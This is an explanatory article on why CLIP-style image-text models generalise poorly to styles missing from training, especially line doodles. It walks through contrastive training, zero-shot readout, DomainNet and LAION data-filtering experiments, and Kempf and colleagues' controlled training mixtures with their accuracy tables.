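# Why CLIP-style models may fail on image domains absent from training: shared input features and shared internal circuits

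## How CLIP-style models classify images, and what it means for a domain to be absent from training

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training a neural network to match images with text. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and the name now covers both the method and the resulting models. Before then, image classifiers usually learned a fixed list of classes from images that people had labelled by hand. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained a network to match each image with its caption. Such a network can then sort images into classes that nobody labelled for it, as long as the classes have names.

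CLIP-style models can fail on kinds of images that their training did not cover, most clearly on quick line doodles. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) argue that these failures happen because the images share few features with the training images, so the model builds few internal features and circuits common to both.

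### Training on pairs of images and captions

A CLIP model has two networks. The image encoder, either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, turns an image into a list of numbers. The text encoder, a Transformer, does the same for a caption. A linear projection then maps each list into a shared space, where it is scaled to length 1 to give an embedding. The dot product of two embeddings therefore equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

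Training runs on batches of $N$ pairs. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ that of its caption. Comparing every image with every caption gives an $N \times N$ table of similarities with the true pairs on the diagonal, and training raises the diagonal relative to everything else. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

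The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The number $t$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Training adjusts $t$ along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100. They point out that with their batches of 32,768 pairs, each training step amounts to a new classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

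The loss has no term specific to object classes. If captions mention that a picture is a sketch, distinguishing sketches from photographs lowers the loss, just as distinguishing dogs from cats does.

SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), is a variant of CLIP that changes only the loss. In CLIP's formula, a higher probability for one caption leaves less for the rest. SigLIP instead treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether that image and caption belong together.

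$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(b + t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The bias $b$ is a learned number that starts at −10. Only one cell in $N$ holds a true pair, so it makes sense to begin from "no": at zero similarity, the initial probability of a match is about 0.00005. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of $b$ reversed. The paper's own pseudocode agrees with the form above.)

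The difference mostly disappears after training. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), SigLIP usually classifies images as CLIP does, by comparing the scores of all candidate classes. The bias adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out.

### From class names to a classifier

Researchers call classification with CLIP "zero-shot" because they give the model no labelled examples from the dataset they test it on. The model may still have seen images of the same kind during training.

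The procedure has three steps.

1. Put each class name into a set of caption templates, such as "a photo of a {class}."
2. Run the captions through the text encoder, average the embeddings that belong to one class, and scale the average back to length 1. This gives the class weight.
3. Run the image through the image encoder and take the cosine similarity between its embedding and each class weight. The highest one wins.

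For a class $c$, $n$ templates and a text encoder $g$ with outputs of length 1, the second step, as Kempf and colleagues define it, comes to

$$\mathbf{m}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(c_k), \qquad \mathbf{w}_c = \frac{\mathbf{m}_c}{\lVert\mathbf{m}_c\rVert}$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th template with the class name filled in, $\mathbf{m}_c$ is the plain average and $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the class weight.

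Templates help because the texts in CLIP's training data were seldom single words, and because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Radford and colleagues averaged over 80 templates for ImageNet. Kempf and colleagues used OpenAI's templates, which already mention paintings and sketches, and added others such as "a quickdraw of a {class}." Averaging is meant to reduce the effect of the style wording and keep the object. It gives each class one weight vector, so the classifier compares both a photograph of a dog and a doodle of a dog with the same vector.

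This example, with invented numbers, has three classes, two templates and embeddings of three numbers each. The image is a sketch of a dog, and its embedding is (0.64, 0.60, 0.48).

| Class | "a photo of a …" | "a sketch of a …" | Average | Class weight | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.88, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.923 |
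| cat | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.80, 0.30) | (0.33, 0.88, 0.33) | 0.901 |
| banana | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | (0.30, 0.30, 0.80) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.88) | 0.835 |

Each average has length 0.906 because the two captions' embeddings point in somewhat different directions, and dividing by 0.906 gives the class weight. The image's cosine with "dog" is 0.022 higher than its cosine with "cat". Multiplying the cosines by $t$ and applying the softmax function, as the fractions in CLIP's loss do, gives probabilities without changing the order of the classes. At $t = 100$, these are about 90% for dog, 10% for cat and almost nothing for banana.

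A slightly different image embedding, (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), would have changed the answer to "cat". The answer depends on where the image embedding lies relative to the class weights, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the image embedding or the class weight is in the wrong place. The last step, from embedding to class, is called the readout. In an ordinary classifier, training on labelled images fixes the readout, whereas in CLIP the text encoder computes it from whatever list of classes the user supplies.

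### Neurons, features, embeddings and circuits

Many layers of neurons lie between the pixels and the embedding. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, typically replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the resulting number on. That number is the neuron's activation for the image.

The two-part explanation needs two senses of "feature". An input feature is a measurable property of the image, such as an outline or a texture, that helps to predict the class, whether or not any model detects it. An intermediate feature is a property that a particular model represents in its middle layers. For example, a photograph and a doodle of a dog may share an outline that a given model does not use. A participant in the online forum discussion *What is a circuit?* remarks that early work did not clearly separate these two senses.

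*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature in the internal sense more exactly, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons. Sometimes a single neuron is enough to represent a feature. The paper describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one orientation. But it also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. So a neuron that is active for two images may be responding to different things in each.

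An embedding, by contrast, is the final vector that the readout compares with the class weights. Two images can have similar embeddings even if the model computes them differently, so we also need to look at circuits. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. In one of their examples, a dog-head detector draws on earlier features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. If a model relied heavily on fur to find dogs, a doodle, which has no fur, would give that circuit little input. Kempf and colleagues use the word a bit more broadly, for connected components inside a model that carry out a specific task, in their case recognising one class in one domain.

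### Domains, and two ways of being new

Kempf and colleagues use "domain" to mean a group of images that share a style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches. The boundaries between domains are imprecise, and Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that domains are often hard to quantify. They use much broader categories, sorting images mainly by texture into "natural" images, which keep fine texture, and "renditions", which simplify or flatten it. Renditions include sketches, clipart, paintings and doodles.

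Whether a domain is absent from training depends on how finely images are divided into domains. Suppose a training set contains clipart but no doodles. Doodles are a new domain if the two count as separate domains, but if both are grouped as renditions, doodles are only unusual examples of a domain already in the training set.

Kempf and colleagues illustrate their question with cats and dogs. A model is trained on photographs of cats, photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, then tested on sketches of dogs. Classifying these sketches correctly requires compositional generalisation, which means classifying a new pairing of class and domain when each appeared separately in training. In the sketch domain, cat is a seen class and dog an unseen class, even though the training set contains many photographs of dogs.

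If we now remove the sketches of cats, no sketches remain in the training data, though other styles may. The same test then becomes one of domain generalisation. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), defines this problem as learning from one or several related domains to do well on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), makes explicit the underlying assumption that, without data from the test domain, a learner can succeed only if some regularity holds across all the training and test domains. It also distinguishes the problem from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner gets unlabelled images from the test domain.

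### DomainNet and its doodles

Such tests require images of the same classes in several styles, such as drawings and photographs. DomainNet provides these, with about 0.6 million images of 345 classes of common objects in six domains. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset for research on domain adaptation.

| Domain | What the images look like | Images per class, roughly |
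|---|---|---|
| Real | photographs and other real-world images | 510 |
| Painting | artistic depictions, often about as detailed as photographs | 220 |
| Sketch | drawings of an object, mostly grey | 220 |
| Clipart | clipart illustrations | 150 |
| Infograph | informational graphics that include the object | 150 |
| Quickdraw | line doodles from an online game | 500 |

Five of the domains came from image search engines. Peng and colleagues searched for a class name together with a style, such as "aeroplane painting", and downloaded 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing images that didn't fit. They kept an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed, which left 423,500 images.

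Quickdraw comes from Quick, Draw!, a game that Google released in 2016. Players draw everyday objects such as trees and mugs, and a neural network tries to guess the object within 20 seconds, according to Google's *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*. Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018) reports that by late 2018 the company had collected over a billion drawings in 345 categories and had released 50 million of them.

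The released data record each drawing as a series of points with their timing. Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with smooth curves called B-splines and kept 500 drawings per class, 172,500 in all. The resulting images contain only lines. A pencil sketch of a lion can include shading and a textured mane, whereas a doodled lion may be a circle with a jagged ring around it. Doodles and sketches both tend to be grey, so they can seem similar compared with a painting, but a sketch usually shows much more of what a photograph would.

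### Duplicated images and familiar styles

Researchers using a benchmark like DomainNet can deliberately leave a domain out of training. When training data is scraped from the web, it is much harder to know what a model has seen, and there are two different ways a test image may not be new to it.

Sample contamination means that the training data contain the test image itself or a near copy. Domain contamination means that they contain other images in the same style, whatever those images show. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, while someone else's sketch of a teapot is domain contamination.

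Removing training images that closely resemble the test images does not remove the whole domain from training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, pruned training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own images did. In their later paper on domain generalisation, Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that this pruning left many other renditions in the training set. Testing on sketches after such pruning is therefore closer to testing a model that has seen sketches of other things, such as cats, than to testing one that has seen no sketches at all.

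### Effective robustness

Accuracy on an unfamiliar domain is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because a model that is better at classifying ordinary photographs will usually do better on unusual images too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Model A gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, whose images differ in kind from the standard ones. Model B gets 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with only 5 for A.

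Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on ordinary images predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary test. To obtain it, Taori and colleagues plot the two accuracies against each other for many standard ImageNet models, rescale both axes with the logit function, and fit a line. Suppose, with invented values, that the line predicts 70% for a model like A and 82% for one like B. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −6.

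A model with a positive value can still be wrong most of the time, because the prediction it beat may have been low. The value also depends on which models are used to fit the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses models trained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly photographs, as the baseline for CLIP. A CLIP model could do well against that baseline on sketches because what it learned from photographs carries over, or because its training data contained many sketches.

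## What happens when non-photographic images are removed from web-scale training data

When OpenAI released CLIP, it was notably more robust than earlier ImageNet models. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, whereas CLIP loses about 6. Its accuracy also drops less on sketches and artworks. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and researchers needed a series of experiments to find out which difference made it more robust.

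### Ruling out size, captions and the loss

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, training on captions, caption-like prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out dataset size as the explanation because Taori and colleagues had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together, so effective robustness stays about the same.

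To test whether captions make models robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, which already had class labels. They trained one model on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

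Fang and colleagues also tested whether captions help when the images are more varied than ImageNet's. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr images with English text, on which CLIP training does produce a robust model. They first trained an image encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, which learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it to predict class labels, using the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and their text. The two models had similar effective robustness, so a model can get most of the robustness benefit with very little language.

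Prompts and the contrastive loss also contributed little to effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts, and any gain in effective robustness was no larger than the gain from mixing a model's answers with random guesses. Models trained on ImageNet alone with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the training images, but this is still broad because web-scale datasets contain both more varied photographs than ImageNet and far more sketches, paintings and clipart.

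### Pruning images that resemble the test images

One suspicion was that web data contain the test images or something close to them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* gives some support for this. Its test sets include ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which has art and other renditions of 200 of them. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, had near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches that resembled little in LAION to up to 69% on those with duplicates there.

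Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. As their measure of similarity $s$, they took the cosine between two images' embeddings in an already trained CLIP model. They then removed a training image $x$ if, for some test image $t$,

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

Suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog, and the closest image in ImageNet's training set has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to the sketch must then be removed, whether it is a copy of that sketch or a different drawing of a dog. A sketch of a teapot with a similarity of 0.4 can be kept.

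The data for the retrained models came from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its many near duplicates, and from ImageNet's training images. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
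| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

The CLIP model trained on the pruned data kept most of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, scoring 44.78%. An ImageNet-trained model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that training images very similar to the test images were not the main reason for CLIP's performance, though they contributed, and that CLIP learned features that generalise better because its training data was large and diverse.

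Other sketches were still in the training data, so they did not present this as a test on a new domain. Such a test would have required deciding whether each of 200 million images belonged to the domain, and they doubted that anyone could do this fairly. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

### Sorting 200 million images

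A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made such a distinction, using texture to separate natural images from renditions. They still counted a blurry or watermarked photograph as natural if its texture was intact. A third label, "ambiguous", covered mixtures of the two, such as a tattoo with much of the arm in view, as well as images that mainly contain text.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 1,000 from each of 12 ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them. Apart from Quickdraw, whose 1,000 images were all renditions, the test sets contained some images that did not fit their names. Of 1,000 images from DomainNet's Painting domain, 101 were natural, and of 1,000 from its Real domain, 111 were renditions.

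Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the labelled LAION images to train and compare several domain classifiers, all built on CLIP. They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each threshold so that 98% of the images a classifier accepted in a validation set belonged to its domain. Because the thresholds were so strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and 35% of the renditions.

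Applied to LAION-200M, they produced two training sets:

- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million images

The remaining 127 million or so images went into neither dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, so that correctly classifying a photograph mixed in with the paintings would no longer count as success on paintings.

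A precision of 98% would still leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that don't belong there. But any renditions among them would make a model trained on LAION-Natural better at renditions, so they can't explain poor performance on them. Few doodles should remain, since the strict classifiers labeled only 0.09% of Quickdraw as natural.

### Accuracy with and without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. One set was LAION-Natural, others replaced some of LAION-Natural's images with renditions, and a random sample from LAION-200M served as a comparison. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets (including Quickdraw).

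| Training set | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Renditions, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 | 21.98 |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 | 40.48 |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 | 41.46 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 | 40.66 |

Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 24 points, from 17.81% to 42.07%. Accuracy on natural images fell by only about one point. The total number of images stayed the same, so the gain can't come from a larger training set. The effect is large, and because it comes from changing the training data directly, it is much stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and accuracy.

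The model trained without renditions still scored 17.81%, whereas guessing would give well under 1% on these test sets. A good deal of what the model learned from photographs therefore carried over.

To see whether more data would close the gap, Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison at five sizes: 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. At each size $n$ they divided the accuracy of a model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on a random sample of LAION-200M:

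$$r(n) = \frac{\text{acc}(n \text{ images from LAION-Natural})}{\text{acc}(n \text{ images from LAION-200M})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training only on natural images made no difference to accuracy. The ratio was around 1 or above on the cleaned natural test sets. It was around 0.4 on most cleaned rendition sets, so the model trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the other model's accuracy. The averages in the table give a slightly higher ratio for renditions at 57 million images, 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45.

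The ratio hardly changed between 4 and 57 million images. More photographs help with renditions, but not enough to catch up with ordinary web data. For example, if the model trained on photographs went from 4% to 16% as the data grew, and the model trained on ordinary web data went from 10% to 40%, the ratio would be 0.4 both times, but the difference between them would widen from 6 points to 24.

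Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales. The ratio is stable over more than a tenfold range of scales, which is a decent reason to think so. But OpenAI's CLIP was trained on about seven times as many images as their largest model, and nobody has run this comparison at that size.

A further experiment added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. So models seem to learn much from photographs that is useful for drawings, and a modest number of drawings lets them use it. Any explanation of the failure should account for both the large loss of accuracy without renditions and the small number of renditions needed to recover much of it.

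### A second look at the pruning study

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a domain classifier to check what the earlier pruning had left behind. At the strict thresholds, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and at least 6.4% of the version pruned against six test sets. The number of clearly recognisable renditions fell from nearly 16 million to about 12 million, so about three quarters remained.

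These images remained because the pruning rule removed only images close to a particular test image. The similarity threshold for removal also depended on ImageNet, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are also renditions. Where one of these renditions resembled a test sketch, the threshold was high, so similar sketches in LAION could stay.

The expected 14% came from ImageNet-trained models, which had seen perhaps 5,000 clear renditions. The pruned CLIP model had seen about 12 million, so its 30-point advantage on sketches could have come from those renditions rather than from scale or varied photographs. The LAION-Natural results suggest that much of it did, because CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R fell much closer to that of ImageNet-trained models when it was trained without renditions.

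The older result is still good evidence on the narrower question of compositional generalisation, because CLIP did well on sketches of ImageNet's classes when trained without the sketches most similar to the test images. The test is imperfect because some drawings of the same classes probably remained in the training data. Kempf and colleagues later controlled this directly by using smaller training mixtures.

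The new results also make Fang and colleagues' conclusion more specific. Among the properties of the training images, the presence of renditions matters most for robustness on sketches and art. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as CLIP trained on ordinary web data on unusual photographs, such as household objects from odd angles, so a different property matters most for those images.

### Why the missing images matter

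These experiments show that a model needs images of a domain to do well on it, but they don't show why. Drawings may have too little in common with photographs for anything learned from photographs to apply. Or they may have plenty in common, but a model trained only on photographs comes to rely on features the two don't share, such as texture. Either explanation would produce the same drop in accuracy.

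Removing renditions also removes their captions, so the text encoder is trained on fewer phrases like "a sketch of a dog", and the class weights may get worse as well as the image embeddings. The mix of objects can change too, since some, such as dragons and mermaids, appear almost only in renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for which objects appear in their two datasets, and they expect the objects to differ. Part of the drop in performance could therefore come from how often each concept appeared in training, regardless of style.

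Nor do averages over seven rendition test sets reveal much about any one of them, such as Quickdraw.

### Doodles and current models

Doodles are difficult even for CLIP models trained on unfiltered web data. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the zero-shot accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on each DomainNet domain. They then tried to make the model forget DomainNet by training its image encoder until a classifier would struggle to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing normal training on 595,000 captioned images. As a control, they ran the normal training alone. Accuracies are in percent.

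| Domain | Zero-shot | After normal training only | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| Clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Sketch | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| Painting | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| Infograph | 41.6 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Quickdraw | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |

The model's limited ability to recognize doodles was evidently easy to lose. Its accuracy on Quickdraw was far below its accuracy on the other domains from the start. The control, which barely affected most other domains, reduced Quickdraw accuracy by a third, and unlearning reduced it to chance level for 345 classes.

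Unlearning a domain, however, is a poor substitute for retraining without it. Accuracy fell by 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than 2 on ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure seems to have removed something specific to DomainNet rather than knowledge of sketches in general.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) also reports that CLIP performs poorly on Quickdraw, and suggests that doodles differ greatly from CLIP's training data. This explanation is plausible, but low accuracy can't establish it.

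The evidence is less direct for encoders from 2025 and 2026. *SigLIP 2* (2025), the paper on Google's successor to SigLIP, reports better zero-shot classification than SigLIP, but its main comparison does not include DomainNet. Zero-shot accuracies on individual DomainNet domains are also hard to find for MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two newer models from Meta.

The most encouraging figure comes from *PenGPT* (Greydanus, 2026), which trained a model to draw line sketches from a phrase. SigLIP 2 ranked the right label first among 345 for about 76% of the drawings. This isn't comparable with the 12% figure, because the drawing model learned from several sketch datasets, including only the best 0.5% of Quick, Draw!, as ranked by a score based on CLIP embeddings. It also received its instructions as SigLIP 2 embeddings, and Greydanus warns that it may have learned to make drawings that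 suit SigLIP 2. The result suggests that SigLIP 2 can connect clean line drawings with the names of objects, but it doesn't show how well SigLIP 2 would do on hurried human doodles.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) uses Quickdraw with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, but to test whether they recognise when an image lies outside a given dataset, not to test zero-shot classification. By one of its measures, doodles are harder than sketches for every encoder. With photographs from the SSB-hard benchmark as the outside images, the score falls from 94.4 on sketches to 70.0 on doodles for CLIP, from 94.0 to 82.5 for SigLIP 2, and from 94.5 to 62.2 for Perception Encoder. So doodles are still difficult for recent encoders in at least one task. They were clearly the weak domain for the older CLIP model, but whether they are still the weak domain in zero-shot classification for recent encoders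 is an open question.

Doodles are hard to recognise partly because many are unfinished. *SEA* (2026), which compares sketch datasets, reports that a recognition model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.29 on Quick, Draw! drawings and 0.62 on TU-Berlin, another collection of human sketches. An accuracy of 12% may therefore reflect bad drawings as well as a lack of training on doodles. Separating the two causes requires testing a second model, trained on doodles of the same classes, to find out how many of the drawings a model can recognise at all.

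## Controlled training mixtures and the failure on doodles

Kempf and colleagues trained such a model as part of a larger experiment. They built their main training sets from DomainNet and about half a million captioned ImageNet photographs, whereas the LAION experiments used up to 57 million images. Both datasets have class labels, so the researchers could choose which classes a model saw in which style. Their models are much less accurate than CLIP models trained on web-scale data, so the differences in accuracy between models trained on different sets are more informative than the accuracies alone.

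### Four training mixtures

Every mixture starts from the same base of mostly photographs. Most of it comes from ImageNet-Captions, the ImageNet images whose original Flickr text Fang and colleagues recovered. ImageNet's classes don't match DomainNet's well. For example, ImageNet has over 100 classes for dog breeds, while DomainNet has a single class for dogs. Kempf and colleagues therefore added photographs from DomainNet's Real domain so that the base covers all 345 DomainNet classes.

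They then added different parts of the other five domains. The table shows the four mixtures when sketches are the test domain.

| Mixture | Name in the paper | Clipart, infographs, paintings, doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Natural-only | none | none |
| Test domain left out | Leave-out-domain | all 345 classes | none |
| Photographs plus part of the test domain | CG low-diversity | none | 330 classes |
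| All domains, but only part of the test domain | CG high-diversity | all 345 classes | 330 classes |

"CG" stands for compositional generalisation. Both CG mixtures include photographs of all 345 classes and some sketches, but no sketches of the 15 remaining classes. Leaving out the test domain removes all DomainNet sketches from training, so the same test then measures domain generalisation.

Kempf and colleagues repeated this with each of the five domains as the test domain. All five tests use the same photographs-only mixture, which is a single file in the paper's code, *understanding-clip-ood* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025).

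Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that DomainNet's Real domain includes some renditions, so the base is not entirely photographs. A little of a base-trained model's accuracy on clipart or sketches may come from these renditions. They are unlikely to matter for doodles, which come from a game rather than from image search engines.

DomainNet has no captions, so Kempf and colleagues generated them from six templates. About half the captions name the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and the rest use a neutral word such as "image" or "picture".

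### The test images

The 15 unseen classes are aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. Kempf and colleagues drew them at random from the 147 DomainNet classes that correspond to exactly one ImageNet class. They took at most one from each broader category, such as mammals or tools, and rejected a few that seemed too similar to classes they had already chosen.

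Each domain's test set contains only images of these 15 classes from that domain. Models trained on all four mixtures are tested on the same images, so a difference in accuracy between them can't come from one model getting easier images. The model has to choose among all 345 class names, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.3%.

The accuracies are balanced, meaning that each class counts equally however many test images it has:

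$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c \in C_2} \frac{\text{correctly classified images of class } c}{\text{all test images of class } c}$$

Here $C_2$ is the set of 15 unseen classes, few enough that a single class can noticeably affect the result. An accuracy of 1.7%, for example, could mean that the model recognised a quarter of the bananas and no images from the other 14 classes. Kempf and colleagues used the same 15 classes in every run, so we can't tell from the variation between runs how much the results depend on which classes were chosen.

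### Keeping the training sets the same size

Adding four domains to a training set would normally enlarge it, and more data could improve accuracy whatever the images looked like. To control for size, Kempf and colleagues removed images at random until the mixtures for a given test domain were about the same size. They kept the proportions between domains, and between classes within a domain, as close as possible to the originals.

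The mixtures don't match exactly in size. The photographs-only mixture is slightly smaller than the others because the same mixture is used for all five test domains. Sizes also differ between test domains, since DomainNet has more than three times as many doodles as clipart images.

Keeping the total fixed also means that adding other domains replaces some of the sketches, so the mixture with all domains contains fewer sketches than the mixture of photographs and sketches. If the mixture with all domains still gives higher accuracy on sketches, the other styles have more than made up for the reduction.

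For the main experiments, Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder and a 12-layer Transformer as the text encoder. They trained each model for 32 passes through its training set, in batches of 1,024 pairs, which is far smaller than the batches OpenAI used. They trained three models on each mixture.

### Accuracy in the five domains

The table gives the average accuracy in percent on the 15 unseen classes, with the variation over the three runs.

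| Training mixture | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 ± 0.7 | 11.8 ± 0.2 | 34.1 ± 1.4 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 19.5 ± 0.7 |
| Test domain left out | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 13.6 ± 0.6 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 | 30.1 ± 1.4 |
| Photographs plus part of the test domain | 17.1 ± 1.2 | 10.8 ± 1.0 | 31.4 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 19.2 ± 2.0 |
| All domains, but only part of the test domain | 27.6 ± 1.5 | 12.7 ± 2.0 | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 28.1 ± 0.8 |

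Kempf and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of domains improves both domain and compositional generalisation. The evidence is strong for clipart and sketches. Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, though the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. On paintings, the model trained on photographs did as well as the models trained on many styles, and accuracy on infographs improved by only a percentage point or two. The benefit seems to depend on which styles are added to the training set and which style the model is tested on. Kempf and colleagues found the same when they added the domains one at a time.

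More surprisingly, training on part of the test domain seldom helped. Adding sketches of 330 classes to the photographs left accuracy on sketches of the other 15 classes at about 19%. Doing the same with clipart, infographs or paintings lowered accuracy by one to three points. When the training data also contained the other styles, including part of the test domain made little difference for most domains compared with leaving it out. One likely reason is that the model learns to associate the test style with only those 330 classes.

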